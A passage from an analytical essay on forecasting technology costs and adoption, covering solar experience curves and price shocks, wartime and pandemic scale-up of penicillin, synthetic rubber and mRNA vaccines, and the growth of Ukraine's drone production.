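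They tested this on historical data for 53 technologies, using six years of data at a time to forecast up to 20 years ahead, and compared more than 6,000 forecasts with what happened. The errors were larger than the formula implies because good years tend to follow good years and bad years tend to follow bad ones, so surprises cancel out more slowly than if they were independent. Once they allowed for that, the errors grew with time about as predicted. At long horizons, actual progress was slightly slower than the trend.

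The solar panel data cover 33 yearly changes in log cost, with μ = −0.10 and K = 0.15. The expected change from 2013 to 2030 is −1.7, meaning the price would fall from 82 cents a watt to about 15 cents. The simple formula gives a standard error of 0.76, and so a chance of about 1% that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013. Allowing for runs of good and bad years raises that chance to about 5%, the published figure. The same method gives a central forecast of 30 cents a watt for 2023. Baumgärtner and Farmer put the actual cost that year at about 26 cents.

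Way and colleagues replaced the time trend with an experience curve, using the same kind of error bars, and most later solar costs fell inside the 95% ranges. They also point to a 2010 forecast of 2020 solar costs that used only a simple experience curve. It was far more accurate than any projection from the IEA or the integrated assessment models of the time.

In the newest forecast in this line, Baumgärtner and Farmer expect solar electricity to cost about $8 per megawatt-hour by 2050 if the trend holds, compared with an average of $97 across countries in 2022. They don't think current growth can last, since at present rates wind and solar would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036. With slower growth, the experience curve gives $12 to $15. They also argue that Chinese manufacturing accounts for only 0.05% of solar's total fall in cost, but they get this figure by dividing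 a factor of 5 by a factor of 10,000. Cost reductions multiply, so it makes more sense to compare logarithms, which puts China's share at about 17%.

Forecasting how much solar people will install is much harder than forecasting its price. Wagenvoort built a forecasting method from 120 histories of technology growth and found that standard S-curve fits tend to put the ceiling too low, sometimes even after 30% of the curve is visible. That bias would have pushed a forecaster toward underestimating solar, as the IEA did. His forecast for solar in 2050 has a median of about 80,000 terawatt-hours a year, comparable to all the useful energy the world consumes now, and a 90% range from 13,000 to 470,000.

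All of this work comes from one group, which uses solar as its standard example. The tests on 50-odd technologies are better evidence for the method than solar is, because solar forecasts would not have attracted attention if the trend had broken in 1995.

### What a price rise is worth

Buyers switch when the new technology costs less than the old one, so a rise in the price of the old energy has the same effect as a fall in the price of the new. Forecasters can use the experience curve to convert one into the other.

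Suppose the old energy becomes 30% dearer. Without the rise, solar would have had to get cheaper by a factor of 1.3 to be equally attractive. At a 20% learning rate, the number of doublings n that would achieve this satisfies 0.8^n = 1/1.3, so

n = ln(1.3) / ln(1.25) ≈ 1.2

If capacity doubles every three years, the price rise is equivalent to about 3.5 years of ordinary progress. Solar capacity has recently grown at close to that pace, from about 400 GW at the end of 2017 to about 2,800 GW at the end of 2025. The table gives the years gained for other price rises and doubling times.

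| Rise in the price of the old energy | Doublings it replaces | Capacity doubles every 2 years | Every 3 years | Every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | 0.9 years | 1.3 years | 2.1 years |
| 30% | 1.2 | 2.4 years | 3.5 years | 5.9 years |
| 100% | 3.1 | 6.2 years | 9.3 years | 15.5 years |

The effect of a price shock depends on how close solar already was to the price of grid electricity. If a buyer pays 10 cents for a unit of grid electricity and solar costs 12 cents, a 30% rise in the grid price immediately makes solar cheaper. If solar costs 20 cents, the same rise shortens the wait until the buyer switches from about nine years to about six, with no visible change at the time. This is why the much larger oil shocks of the 1970s did not make solar dominant. In both cases falling costs were already making solar competitive and the shock brings the switch forward, but observers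 notice this only when the switch is immediate.

Baumgärtner and Farmer find that the cost of solar electricity varies about tenfold between countries. Differences in how much electricity a panel produces, mostly due to sunshine, explain about half of this variation, and construction costs and interest rates explain about a quarter each. A worldwide rise in fuel prices therefore leads buyers to switch to solar in some countries but not in others.

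The calculation treats the price rise as permanent, but a buyer who expects gas to be cheap again in a year has much less reason to install panels that last for decades. It also compares costs per unit of electricity, which leaves out the cost of the batteries or backup power that a user needs after dark.

### Pakistan after 2022

In Pakistan, solar power was close to becoming cheaper than grid electricity. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 drove up the price of the imported gas that fuels many of the country's power stations, and electricity tariffs climbed steeply. Households, farms and factories began buying Chinese panels. Ember, an energy think tank, counted about 17 GW of panel imports in 2024, roughly twice as much as the year before.

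Panels were getting cheaper at the same time. Chinese manufacturers had built too many factories and fell into a price war in 2023, as Caixin Global's *China solar exports surge in early sign of industry's recovery* (2026) recounts. Import figures alone therefore can't separate the effect of cheaper panels from that of more expensive grid power.

Pakistan's solar boom has lasted. The country imported 2.15 GW of Chinese panels in June 2026, 0.96 GW in July and 1.15 GW in August, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *China's PV Module Exports in August 2026* (2026). The total of about 4.3 GW matches the yearly pace of 2024. Shanghai Metals Market still points to high local electricity tariffs. The gas price spike of 2022 passed, but the old energy stayed expensive for Pakistani users, so the worked example applies to them.

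### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz, 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel launched missile strikes on Iran, and within days Iran had severely restricted oil and gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz (BloombergNEF, *Six Months In*, 2026). Some analysts expected the rush for fuel to hurt clean technology sales (Wills and Newman, *China's surging cleantech exports show oil isn't king*, 2026). But in March, China exported 68 GW of solar equipment, twice as much as in February and 49% more than the previous record.

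The geography gives some evidence that the war caused the increase in Chinese solar exports. RenewEconomy's *Solar surge* (2026) reports that exports to Africa rose by 176% to 10 GW and exports to Asia doubled to 39 GW. Both regions depend heavily on fuel from the Middle East, and together they accounted for three-quarters of the increase, according to Semafor's *Chinese solar exports hit record high in March* (2026). CFR's *China and Climate* lists rises of 141% for India, 384% for Malaysia and 391% for Ethiopia.

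But March was also the last month in which Chinese exporters could claim back value-added tax. Ending the rebate, which China had announced in January, added about 9% to the cost of panels. An analyst quoted in pv magazine's *Chinese solar exports surge 125% in March on policy change rush* (2026) concluded that buyers were mostly trying to beat the deadline. In her count, Europe took 35% of shipments and the Middle East very little. Her figures add up to about 37 GW, against Ember's 68 GW, presumably because Ember also counts the cells and wafers that factories abroad assemble into panels.

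A 9% rise in the price of panels has little effect on whether solar is profitable. Panels are only part of the cost of a solar plant, so on Baumgärtner and Farmer's figures the whole plant would cost perhaps 2 to 4% more, an increase that ordinary progress offsets within months. But the rise strongly affects when importers order. An importer who plans to buy in May and knows that the price will rise in April has good reason to buy in March instead. A surge in orders before an announced deadline is therefore weak evidence that more people want solar.

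Ember analyst Euan Graham told reporters that the coming months would show how much of the surge came from the rebate and how much was "additional demand", according to Mongabay's *China solar exports hit all-time record in March* (2026).

Exports fell back in those months. From May to August, China shipped roughly 16 to 20 GW of panels a month. August exports were 39% lower than a year earlier, and the January to August total was down 10%, according to Shanghai Metals Market. Malaysia, which had one of the largest increases in March, took 0.09 GW of panels in August. UA.News' *China's solar equipment exports fell 6.4% in September* (2026) reported that exports of cells and panels that month were 6.4% lower by weight than a year earlier, and 9.5% lower for the year so far. The number of cells exported rose by 21% in October, but UA.News' *Chinese solar cell exports rose 21% in October* (2026)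 attributes part of this to another deadline, with buyers stocking up before new US import measures took effect on 4 December.

Most of the March record was therefore early buying, but the war may still have raised exports. Without it, they might have fallen further after the rebate ended, and counts of finished panels miss the growing share of Chinese equipment now exported as cells and wafers. The Chinese investment bank CICC estimated that the conflict could raise China's solar exports by 17.5% but potential demand by only about 5%, as Caixin Global reported. The 5% estimate looks like a more plausible measure of the war's effect on demand than the doubling in March, but nobody has yet published a comparison of exposed and sheltered countries, which would settle the question.

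Even if the whole March increase of 34 GW had been new demand, it would have lowered the price of solar panels by only about 0.4%, assuming a 20% learning rate. With 2,800 GW already installed, 34 GW is less than a fiftieth of a doubling. In 2010, when the world had about 40 GW, the same increase would have been nine-tenths of a doubling and would have cut the price by about 18%. If production does drive cost, each gigawatt that governments subsidised in the 2000s cut the price by a much larger percentage than a gigawatt does now.

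## Governments that paid for capacity in advance: penicillin, synthetic rubber and mRNA vaccines

A price rise can make buyers switch to a product already on sale, but it does much less for a product that hardly anyone makes. Hardly anyone made penicillin, synthetic rubber or messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines when the war or pandemic that created mass demand for them began. Governments paid for factories and promised to buy the output, often before anyone knew whether the product would work at scale, and all three reached mass supply within about three years.

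### Running the steps together

A drug company normally tests a candidate drug in animals, then in larger and larger human trials, applies for approval, and only then builds a full-scale factory. Most candidates fail and each step costs more than the one before, so this order saves money but takes longer.

A government that wants to save time in an emergency can fund several candidates at once, pay for factories while trials are still running, let trial phases overlap and guarantee a market. Economists call payments for research and factories "push" funding and promises to buy the product "pull" funding.

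A simple calculation shows why governments do this and firms usually don't. Suppose a factory costs C, the product works with probability p, and building the factory early makes the product available D days sooner, with each day worth V. Building early pays if

p × D × V > (1 − p) × C

The left side is the expected value of the time saved, and the right side is the expected loss from a factory that turns out to be useless. Rearranging gives p > C / (C + D × V). If a factory costs $1 billion and saves 180 days, a firm that would earn $2 million a day should build early only when it is at least 74% sure the product will work. If each day is worth $2 billion to the country, the government should build early at any probability above about 0.3%.

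The second figure is plausible for a pandemic. Gross and Sampat (2021), in *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19*, cite an estimate that Covid-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion in economic and health losses through 2021. That is about $24 billion a day from March 2020, so an earlier vaccine would have saved $2 billion a day by preventing less than a tenth of the damage.

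The atomic bomb project took this approach furthest. In early 1942, nobody knew which of five methods would produce enough material for a bomb, so the US government planned pilot plants for all five. Two had failed by early 1943.

### Penicillin

Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist at St Mary's Hospital in London, noticed in September 1928 that a mould had killed the bacteria around it on a culture dish. His assistants could not isolate the active substance, penicillin, which was very unstable. His 1929 paper mentioned medical treatment only in passing. According to the American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin*, penicillin's main use then seemed to be separating different kinds of bacteria in the laboratory. Fleming suggested putting it on wounds, but Cullen (1944) wrote in *Penicillin* that the idea "lay dormant for ten years".

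Penicillin was neglected more than dismissed outright. Chemists tried to purify it, failed and moved on. In 1939 Howard Florey, Ernst Chain and their colleagues at Oxford took it up again. They needed as much as 500 litres of mould broth a week for their tests, and grew the mould in baths, bedpans and milk churns. In 1940 they showed that penicillin protected mice from a deadly infection. In February 1941 they gave it to Albert Alexander, a policeman with huge abscesses on his face and in his lungs. He improved remarkably within days, but the supply ran out and he died.

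After that, the main obstacle was making enough penicillin. The war had tied up Britain's chemical industry, so in the summer of 1941 Florey and his colleague Norman Heatley travelled to the United States. They smeared the mould on their coats in case somebody stole the vial, according to *The Discovery of Penicillin*. At a Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, Andrew Moyer increased the yield tenfold by adding corn-steep liquor, a by-product of making cornstarch, to the broth.

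The Oxford team had grown the mould on the surface of the broth, so making more penicillin required more trays. Growing it throughout a deep, stirred tank would be far more efficient, but Florey's strain produced only traces of penicillin that way. The best strain the Peoria laboratory found came from a mouldy cantaloupe in a local fruit market and made six times as much penicillin as Fleming's. Researchers elsewhere then used X-rays and ultraviolet light to produce mutants that yielded still more.

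Industry already knew how to grow mould in large vats. Pfizer had made citric acid from mould since 1919, after the First World War disrupted exports of Italian citrus fruit, according to *Antibiotic Resistance and the Biology of History*. Penicillin was harder to make because the mould needed sterile air, the air made the broth foam, the tanks needed cooling, and purification could destroy two-thirds of the product. Pfizer opened the first large deep-tank plant in Brooklyn on 1 March 1944.

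Drug companies had been hesitant in 1941. Florey came away from his tour of them disappointed, and George Merck, the head of Merck & Co., doubted that anyone could make enough penicillin with the methods then available. Alfred Newton Richards, who chaired the government's Committee on Medical Research, told four firms that making it would serve the national interest and that federal support might follow. The war had brought the firms into talks, but a laboratory result changed Merck's mind. At a meeting ten days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, he heard about the corn-steep results and said that if his own laboratory could confirm them, industry would produce the drug.

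The firms also worried that someone would synthesise penicillin and make their fermentation plants worthless. Vannevar Bush, who ran the wartime research agency, thought synthesis was the best way to produce large quantities. The government supported both methods, and the costly attempt at synthesis failed during the war. In 1943 the War Production Board, which allocated industrial materials, took charge of expanding output. It considered more than 175 companies and chose 21. It gave them top priority for construction materials and controlled where every batch went. By 1944 the Army was receiving 85% of US output, according to HistoryNet.

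Henry Welch, who ran the government's testing of antibiotics from 1943, writes in *Certification of Antibiotics* that the United States did not have enough penicillin to treat one patient in 1941, and probably not enough for a hundred in 1942. The American Chemical Society gives US output as 21 billion units in 1943, 1,663 billion in 1944 and more than 6,800 billion in 1945. Cullen put the minimum dose at about 100,000 units a day, so output rose from about 210,000 daily doses in 1943 to 68 million in 1945.

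In 1943 the Army paid up to $20 for 100,000 units of penicillin. That December, Scientific American's *Penicillin Poses Production Problems* reported a cost of about $18,000 a pound, which matches the Army's price if the crude powder contained about 200 units per milligram. The price of a dose fell to 55 cents within three years, according to the USDA Agricultural Research Service. By 1949, 100,000 units cost less than ten cents, and by late 1955 less than two cents.

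Between 1943 and 1949 the price of penicillin fell about 200-fold while cumulative output doubled roughly thirteen times, so the price fell by about a third with each doubling. That is a steeper experience curve than solar power's, but production experience explains only part of it. Much of the saving came from the corn-steep liquor and the cantaloupe mould, which researchers found before large-scale production began.

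Penicillin manufacturers did not depend on Army orders for long. Pharmacies could sell the drug freely from March 1945, and doctors found civilian uses for everything the factories could make. Competition then replaced government orders as the main force in the market, and prices fell. American firms made 19% more penicillin in 1953 than in 1951, but its total value fell from $137 million to $58 million.

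### Synthetic rubber

Chemists had also developed synthetic rubber before the shock that made it valuable. Around 1930, the German company IG Farben made a rubber suitable for tyres from the chemicals butadiene and styrene. Germany backed production in the 1930s because it had no rubber plantations and feared a blockade. In the United States, natural rubber was cheaper, so tyre makers had little reason to switch. Even after war began in Europe, the US government mostly stockpiled natural rubber and planned only a small synthetic industry. The country made about 8,000 tons of synthetic rubber in 1941, mostly special types that cost too much for ordinary tyres.

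In early 1942 Japan captured Malaya and the Dutch East Indies, cutting off about 90% of America's natural rubber supply. The higher cost of synthetic rubber no longer mattered much, because there was little natural rubber to buy.

Patents could have slowed the response, since several companies held different parts of the technology. On 19 December 1941, Standard Oil of New Jersey and the four largest American tyre makers agreed to share patents and technical information under a government agency. They settled on a common recipe, so one plant could use another's improvements. The government paid for and owned the plants, hired private companies to run them for a fee, and bought the rubber.

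The government also built plants for two ways of making butadiene, the main ingredient in synthetic rubber. Oil companies wanted to make it from petroleum, while senators from farm states wanted to make it from grain alcohol. The petroleum route was cheaper in the long run, but the alcohol plants started sooner and supplied most of the butadiene in the critical early years.

American factories made about 230,000 tons of synthetic rubber in 1943 and more than 700,000 tons in 1944. By then, most of the rubber the country used was synthetic.

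The wartime programme made synthetic rubber a serious competitor to natural rubber, but did not secure its position. Natural rubber regained much of the market after the war. Congress kept synthetic rubber in use by requiring manufacturers to use a minimum share of it in some products, and the Korean War then pushed natural rubber prices up again. When the government sold most of its plants to private companies in 1955, synthetic rubber accounted for more than half of American rubber use.

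### How much of the cost fall came from volume?

Solar power's history doesn't show whether a government can make a technology cheaper simply by ordering a lot of it. Wartime orders are a better test because price had little influence on them. A US review board that examined military purchasing in 1943 wrote that "the criterion is not low costs but victory".

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used those orders as a natural experiment. Their basic equation is

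Δlog c = −a − b × Δlog Z

Here c is the cost of one unit, Z is cumulative production, and Δ is the change from one month to the next. a is progress over time regardless of how much a factory makes, and b is the effect of production experience. The two are hard to tell apart when production grows steadily, as in peacetime, but wartime orders for a weapon surged and then dropped. If experience matters, costs should fall fastest when cumulative production grows fastest.

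Monthly production of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, peaked at 400 in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed for each car kept falling. This suggests that the cars did not become cheaper because of the size of the monthly order. This example can't be used to separate the effect of experience from that of time, because both were still increasing, so the economists pooled hundreds of products. They assembled three datasets, including cost figures from a once-classified handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives.

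| Data | Number of series | Average fall in cost per month | Share of the fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per aircraft, ship or vehicle | 152 | 6.6% | 33% |
| Unit cost of munitions | 523 | 0.8% | 60% |
| Army contract prices | 10, of which 7 in the main estimate | 0.8% | 54% |

In the labour data, cumulative production grew by about 20% a month and b was about 0.22, so experience accounts for a fall of about 4.4% a month. The time trend accounts for the remaining 2.2%. On average across the three datasets, experience and the time trend each explain about half of the fall, and the version published in 2022 also reports "roughly similar proportions".

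The estimated effect of cumulative production is much smaller than a simple experience curve would suggest. In the labour data, each doubling of cumulative production cut labour hours by about 14%, and in the munitions data it cut unit costs by only about 4%. If half of solar's cost decline also came from the passage of time, a doubling of production brought about by subsidies would lower panel prices by about 10%, rather than the 20% the usual curve implies.

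However, the time trend in these data also depended on the war. A fall of 2.2% a month is about 23% a year, far too fast for ordinary industrial progress. The trend includes anything that helped all the factories at once, such as new machinery and the huge federal research effort of those years. Lafond and colleagues could not measure research spending by product. A government that copied only the large orders might therefore get about half of the effect, while one that copied the whole mobilisation might get more.

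The finding is also less certain for prices than for labour. When the economists allowed each Army branch its own time trend, the effect of experience on contract prices disappeared, though the estimate was imprecise. They left out one branch, which bought clothing and other common goods, because its prices had risen. Factories had made such goods in large quantities for decades, so even wartime orders added relatively little experience. Large orders should lower costs most for new products.

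### mRNA vaccines before 2020

Cells use mRNA as instructions for making proteins. An mRNA vaccine contains the instructions for one piece of a virus. The body's cells make that piece, and the immune system learns to recognise it. To target a different virus, a developer changes the instructions and keeps almost everything else.

For decades most specialists doubted that mRNA vaccines or drugs would work in people. Injected mRNA caused inflammation, the body broke it down quickly, and little of it got into cells. Katalin Karikó, a biochemist at the University of Pennsylvania, repeatedly failed to win grants for her work on mRNA, and the university demoted her in 1995. Most large drug companies left the field to start-ups such as BioNTech and Moderna. At the start of 2020 no regulator had approved an mRNA vaccine or drug, so caution about the technology was still reasonable.

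By then, researchers had answered the main objections. In 2005 Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that altering one of mRNA's chemical building blocks prevented much of the inflammation. Other teams had developed tiny fat particles that protect RNA and carry it into cells, and in 2018 regulators approved a drug that used them to deliver a different type of RNA. Scientists studying MERS, a disease caused by a related coronavirus, had learned how to hold the virus's spike protein in the shape that best trains the immune system. Moderna and BioNTech had tested mRNA vaccines or treatments in people.

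The US government had paid for some of this work. UVA Health's *Analysis Highlights Untapped Potential of RNA Vaccines* reports 178 active federal grants for RNA vaccine research, worth $1.65 billion, the oldest dating from 1997. That total includes grants made after the pandemic started, so it overstates what the government had spent by 2020. Congress had also created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) in 2006 to take emergency vaccines and drugs through late-stage trials and into production.

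### What experts forecast in 2020

Few specialists expected a vaccine within the year. An article in *The New York Times* on 30 April 2020, which Gross and Sampat quote, predicted that one "probably won't arrive any time soon" and noted that the record for developing a vaccine was four years. In May Anthony Fauci, the US government's best-known infectious disease expert, was cautiously optimistic that a vaccine would take one or two years. Other experts estimated 12 to 18 months, according to *A review of COVID-19 vaccines in development* (Sanicas et al., 2020). In a survey of doctors reported in *Physicians' Perspectives on COVID-19*, 23% thought no useful vaccine would ever arrive.

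*Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines* (Kane, Moyer and colleagues, 2020) is the most informative survey. It covered 28 vaccine specialists, with a median of 25 years' experience, in late June 2020. They generally thought the public could get a vaccine in summer 2021 at the earliest, and possibly not until 2022 (Carnegie Mellon University). Their median estimate was a 40% chance that the first large trial would fail to show that its vaccine worked (Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness, 2020).

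US regulators authorised the first vaccine on 11 December 2020, and every American adult was eligible for one by 19 April 2021, so the specialists' best case was a few months too late. They had years of experience with vaccines developed one step at a time, and may have underestimated how much time governments could save by paying to run the steps at the same time. Even in October 2020, with large trials well under way, the Center for Global Development's *COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions* estimated only a 50% chance of a vaccine by the end of April 2021, using a model based on expert interviews.

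These errors were much smaller than those about solar power. Most of the experts expected a vaccine to arrive and were wrong about the date by less than a year. The earlier doubts about mRNA were more serious, because they were about whether the technology would ever work.

### Operation Warp Speed

In February 2020 Peter Navarro, an economic adviser to President Trump, called for a "Manhattan Project" for vaccines. Operation Warp Speed, which began that spring, combined health agencies, the military and private companies. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) had authority to spend less than $3 billion between 2014 and 2018. By April 2021 it had signed Covid-19 contracts worth $26.5 billion, about three-quarters of it for vaccines.

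Warp Speed backed eight vaccines and publicly named six. Moderna's and Pfizer-BioNTech's used mRNA, AstraZeneca's and Johnson & Johnson's used a harmless virus as a carrier, and Novavax's and Sanofi-GSK's used proteins made in a factory. *Operation Warp Speed* (GAO, 2021), a report by Congress's auditors, describes this spread across technologies as a way to reduce risk. If each of the six vaccines had a 40% chance of failing and the failures were independent, the chance that all six would fail would be 0.4⁶, or about 0.4%. The true risk was higher, because all six trained the immune system on the same spike protein and could have failed for the same reason.

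Development of the mRNA vaccines began before Warp Speed existed. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Moderna gave its vaccine to the first volunteer on 16 March. The technology made this early speed possible. Government money mattered more in the next stage, when Moderna built up production while running its final trial, which started on 27 July with $472 million in new federal funding. The GAO found that some trial phases overlapped with each other and with animal studies.

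The pandemic also shortened the trials. A vaccine trial ends when enough participants have caught the disease to compare the vaccine and placebo groups, and Covid-19 was so widespread in late 2020 that this took only four months. With a rarer disease, it would have taken longer no matter how much the federal government spent. Pfizer's trial had about 44,000 participants. Its main analysis counted 162 cases of Covid-19 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group, so the vaccine prevented about 95% of cases. Moderna's trial, with about 30,000 participants, had 185 cases in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group, an efficacy of 94%.

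Pfizer complicates the case for push funding. It took no US money for development and paid for its own factories, though its partner BioNTech received a grant from the German government. Pfizer did accept a $1.95 billion order for 100 million doses, payable only if regulators authorised the vaccine and Pfizer delivered it. Its vaccine was still the first that US regulators authorised. A guaranteed buyer may be enough for a rich company with a promising product, but Moderna had never sold a product and was in a much weaker position to build factories at its own risk.

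The government needed several candidates because, if it had chosen only one in May 2020, it might easily have chosen one of the other four named candidates. US regulators authorised Johnson & Johnson's vaccine in February 2021 and later restricted it because of rare blood clots. Novavax's reached Americans only in 2022, and the other two never won US authorisation.

Warp Speed missed its target of delivering hundreds of millions of doses by the end of 2020. By then only about three million Americans had received a first dose. But less than two years after the pandemic began, mRNA vaccines made up most of the doses given in the United States and the European Union.

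### Federal support since 2025

US government support for mRNA research has since fallen sharply. In May 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services, under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., cancelled a $766 million contract with Moderna for vaccines against bird flu and other diseases. In August it cancelled 22 more mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million, according to Undark's *Under Trump, mRNA Skepticism Threatens a Promising Technology* (2026). Moderna's chief executive said in January 2026 that the company did not plan to invest in new late-stage vaccine trials, and blamed growing opposition to immunisation among US officials.

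The department says that mRNA vaccines do not protect well against respiratory viruses that mutate, such as those that cause flu and Covid-19. Protection against infection did fade as new variants spread, but older types of flu vaccine also need updating every year, and mRNA vaccines are unusually quick to update.

Marty Makary, then the head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gave a different reason in February 2026. He said he believed in the technology, but that companies which had earned more than $50 billion from it "can fund their own research", as BioSpace's *FDA's Makary Backs mRNA Vaccines* (2026) reported. This argument is stronger for vaccines with a large commercial market than for a bird flu vaccine, which a government or charity usually has to fund because nobody will buy it unless a pandemic starts. Moderna began a trial of its bird flu vaccine in about 4,000 adults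 in April 2026, with up to $54.3 million from the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund, according to HealthDay's *Moderna Starts Large Bird Flu Study Despite Earlier HHS Funding Loss* (2026). That sum is about 7% of the value of the cancelled contract, which also covered other vaccines. Weissman told Undark that private money had filled very little of the gap left by federal cuts.

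Regulators have been less hostile than one might expect from the cuts. The FDA refused to review Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine in February 2026 but reversed the decision a week later, and its advisers then backed the vaccine unanimously, according to BioPharma Dive's *Vaccine development*.

mRNA technology has therefore lasted, but it is much less secure than penicillin was five years after the war. Penicillin treated many common infections, so doctors and patients replaced the Army as buyers almost at once. In 2020 mRNA had one proven use, and demand for Covid-19 vaccines fell as the emergency passed. The technology's future depends largely on uses that the pandemic response did not test, such as cancer treatments.

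### What the programmes needed

All three technologies had already worked on a small scale when governments began spending heavily on them. Penicillin had cured infections in mice and briefly reversed one in a man, German factories were making synthetic rubber, and mRNA vaccines had been tested in human volunteers. The money paid for developing and producing them faster and on a larger scale. Vannevar Bush acknowledged in a July 1945 report that most of the war's new technologies had relied on existing basic science.

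The atomic bomb shows that a working prototype is not strictly necessary. The United States began planning pilot plants in early 1942, months before Fermi's reactor produced the first chain reaction. But physicists already knew that fission released spare neutrons, and the government was willing to pay for several methods that might fail. Without at least that much knowledge, more money and urgency may not produce anything in time. The same wartime agency that supported penicillin tested thousands of compounds against malaria, but its main success, chloroquine, arrived too late for the war.

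Each programme also had a measurable target, such as units of penicillin, tons of rubber or cases of Covid-19 prevented. Where the goal was vaguer, the pandemic response was much less organised. Gross and Sampat note that nobody set priorities for research on masks or school closures, and that researchers ran many overlapping trials of the drug hydroxychloroquine.

The third requirement was a buyer large enough to make the investment safe. In wartime that buyer was also the main user, so the Army could order its doctors to use penicillin and hear quickly about any problems. In 2020 the federal government could buy vaccines for the whole country, but it had to distribute them through states, pharmacies and hospitals, and each person could refuse. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat (2020) warn against assuming that the wartime approach will work everywhere. It suits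 products that a government can order by the ton or the dose, and is harder to apply to a technology whose value depends on millions of people changing how they work.

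## Competition between armies: drones in Ukraine

Ukraine's army came to rely on small, cheap drones while fighting an enemy that was adopting them too. Few specialists expected this before 2023, partly because the academic debate was mostly about much larger aircraft.

### Why specialists doubted drones

Scholars questioned talk of a drone revolution well before the invasion. The Diplomat's *Why concerns over drone proliferation are overblown* (2016) called the popular view of drones as a "game-changer" misplaced. Calcara and colleagues (2022) gave two reasons for doubt besides air defences and jamming. They argued that drones do not let weak armies match strong ones, because they need expensive support and trained crews. They also argued that drones do not eliminate close combat, because troops on the ground can still hide.

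A footnote limited the study to large drones, those weighing more than 600 kilograms at take-off, and the war soon proved its conclusions about them right. Turkish-made TB2 drones helped repel Russia's first attack, but Russian missiles then shot most of them down, and they essentially disappeared from the front, according to War on the Rocks.

Cheap, expendable drones were harder to dismiss. In *Air Defense and the Limits of Drone Technology*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) granted that the case for them had some truth. But they argued that a drone good enough to work in defended airspace would cost more, and that defenders had inexpensive ways to bring it down.

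Early losses seemed to support this. Watling, who studies land warfare at the Royal United Services Institute in London, reported that Ukraine lost 90% of the drones it flew before July 2022, and that a quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors, lasted three flights on average. Such losses would be a disaster for an air force. The Arms Control Association's *Learning on the Fly* describes how Russia started the war with this "scarcity logic", saving its military drones for important targets. Watling, however, concluded from the same losses that the number of Ukraine's drones had been decisive.

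Stephen Biddle, a military scholar at Columbia University, argued in *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (Military Times, August 2023) that armies adapt to new weapons by jamming them, spreading out and hiding. He estimated that Ukrainian artillery, with drones finding its targets, caused about eight Russian casualties per hundred shells, compared with three per hundred in the Second World War and two in the First. He saw this as a long, slow trend rather than a revolution.

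Ukraine's army had doubters too. *Game of drones*, a study by the Warsaw research institute OSW, reports that the commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, underestimated drones in 2024 and blocked an initiative by the officer behind the country's separate drone branch.

The best-known dismissal by an arms maker came much later, in March 2026. Armin Papperger, chief executive of the German company Rheinmetall, told *The Atlantic* that Ukraine's work on drones was like playing with Lego and involved no "technological breakthrough", according to Brussels Signal's *CEO of Rheinmetall ridicules Ukrainian drone industry as housewives playing with Lego* (2026). He said the country's biggest drone producers were housewives with 3-D printers in their kitchens. Two days after the interview appeared, Rheinmetall declared its "utmost respect" for Ukrainians, as Cyprus Mail's *Ukraine hits back against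 arms maker CEO's housewives drones comments* (2026) reported. Papperger had a point that the technology wasn't advanced, since most of it came from civilian products, but an army can still depend on such a weapon. His company also sells the tanks and artillery that drones threaten.

### How many drones Ukraine makes

Seven Ukrainian companies were making about 5,000 drones a year in 2022, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a paper from the Australian Army's research centre. People were sceptical when President Volodymyr Zelensky first promised a million a year, Struck-Feshchenko writes in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (2026). OSW puts 2024 output at about 2.2 million.

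Sources disagree about drone numbers for 2025, mainly the number of first-person-view (FPV) drones. These are small drones that a pilot steers by live video, usually to crash them into a target. Molloy gives 4.5 million FPV drones, while OSW expected 4.5 million drones of all kinds, including just over 2 million FPVs.

The number of FPVs was probably between the two. Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Denys Shmyhal* reports that the armed forces received 3 million FPVs that year, nearly 2.5 times as many as in 2024. Novyny.LIVE's *110 миллиардов на дроны* (2026) gives 4.5 million as the number of FPVs the ministry aimed to contract for, which may explain Molloy's figure. In the half-year to January 2026, FPVs made up 1.8 million of the 2.2 million drones the army received, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Війську передано 2,2 млн дронів різного типу за останні пів року* (2026). At that ratio,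 3 million FPVs would mean a total of about 3.7 million drones. Independent analysts cited in TechRadar's *'More than any other country in the world'* (2026) estimate roughly 4 million, including naval drones.

| Year | Drones of all kinds | FPV drones only |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 5,000 | Not yet in wide use |
| 2024 | About 2.2 million | About 1.2 million delivered |
| 2025 | About 4 million | About 3 million delivered |
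| 2026 | 5 to 6 million (independent estimate); 10 million a year (Zelensky) | 8 to 9 million planned |

Going from 5,000 drones to 4 million is an 800-fold rise in three years, or a doubling about every four months. Solar capacity has taken two or three years to double. This comparison slightly overstates how much faster drones grew, because the 2022 figure leaves out home workshops and the many finished drones that Ukraine imported.

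Official figures for 2026 are much higher than outside estimates. The plan for 8 to 9 million FPVs comes from a serving soldier and former member of parliament, in UA.NEWS's *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026). Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) seems to support the higher figures, since the ministry's procurement agency had received almost 3.7 times as many drones by early October as in the same period of 2025. But Interfax-Ukraine reported that the agency took over all of the army's purchasing at the start of 2026, so some of the increase may be orders that used to go through other channels.

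### How much of the damage drones cause

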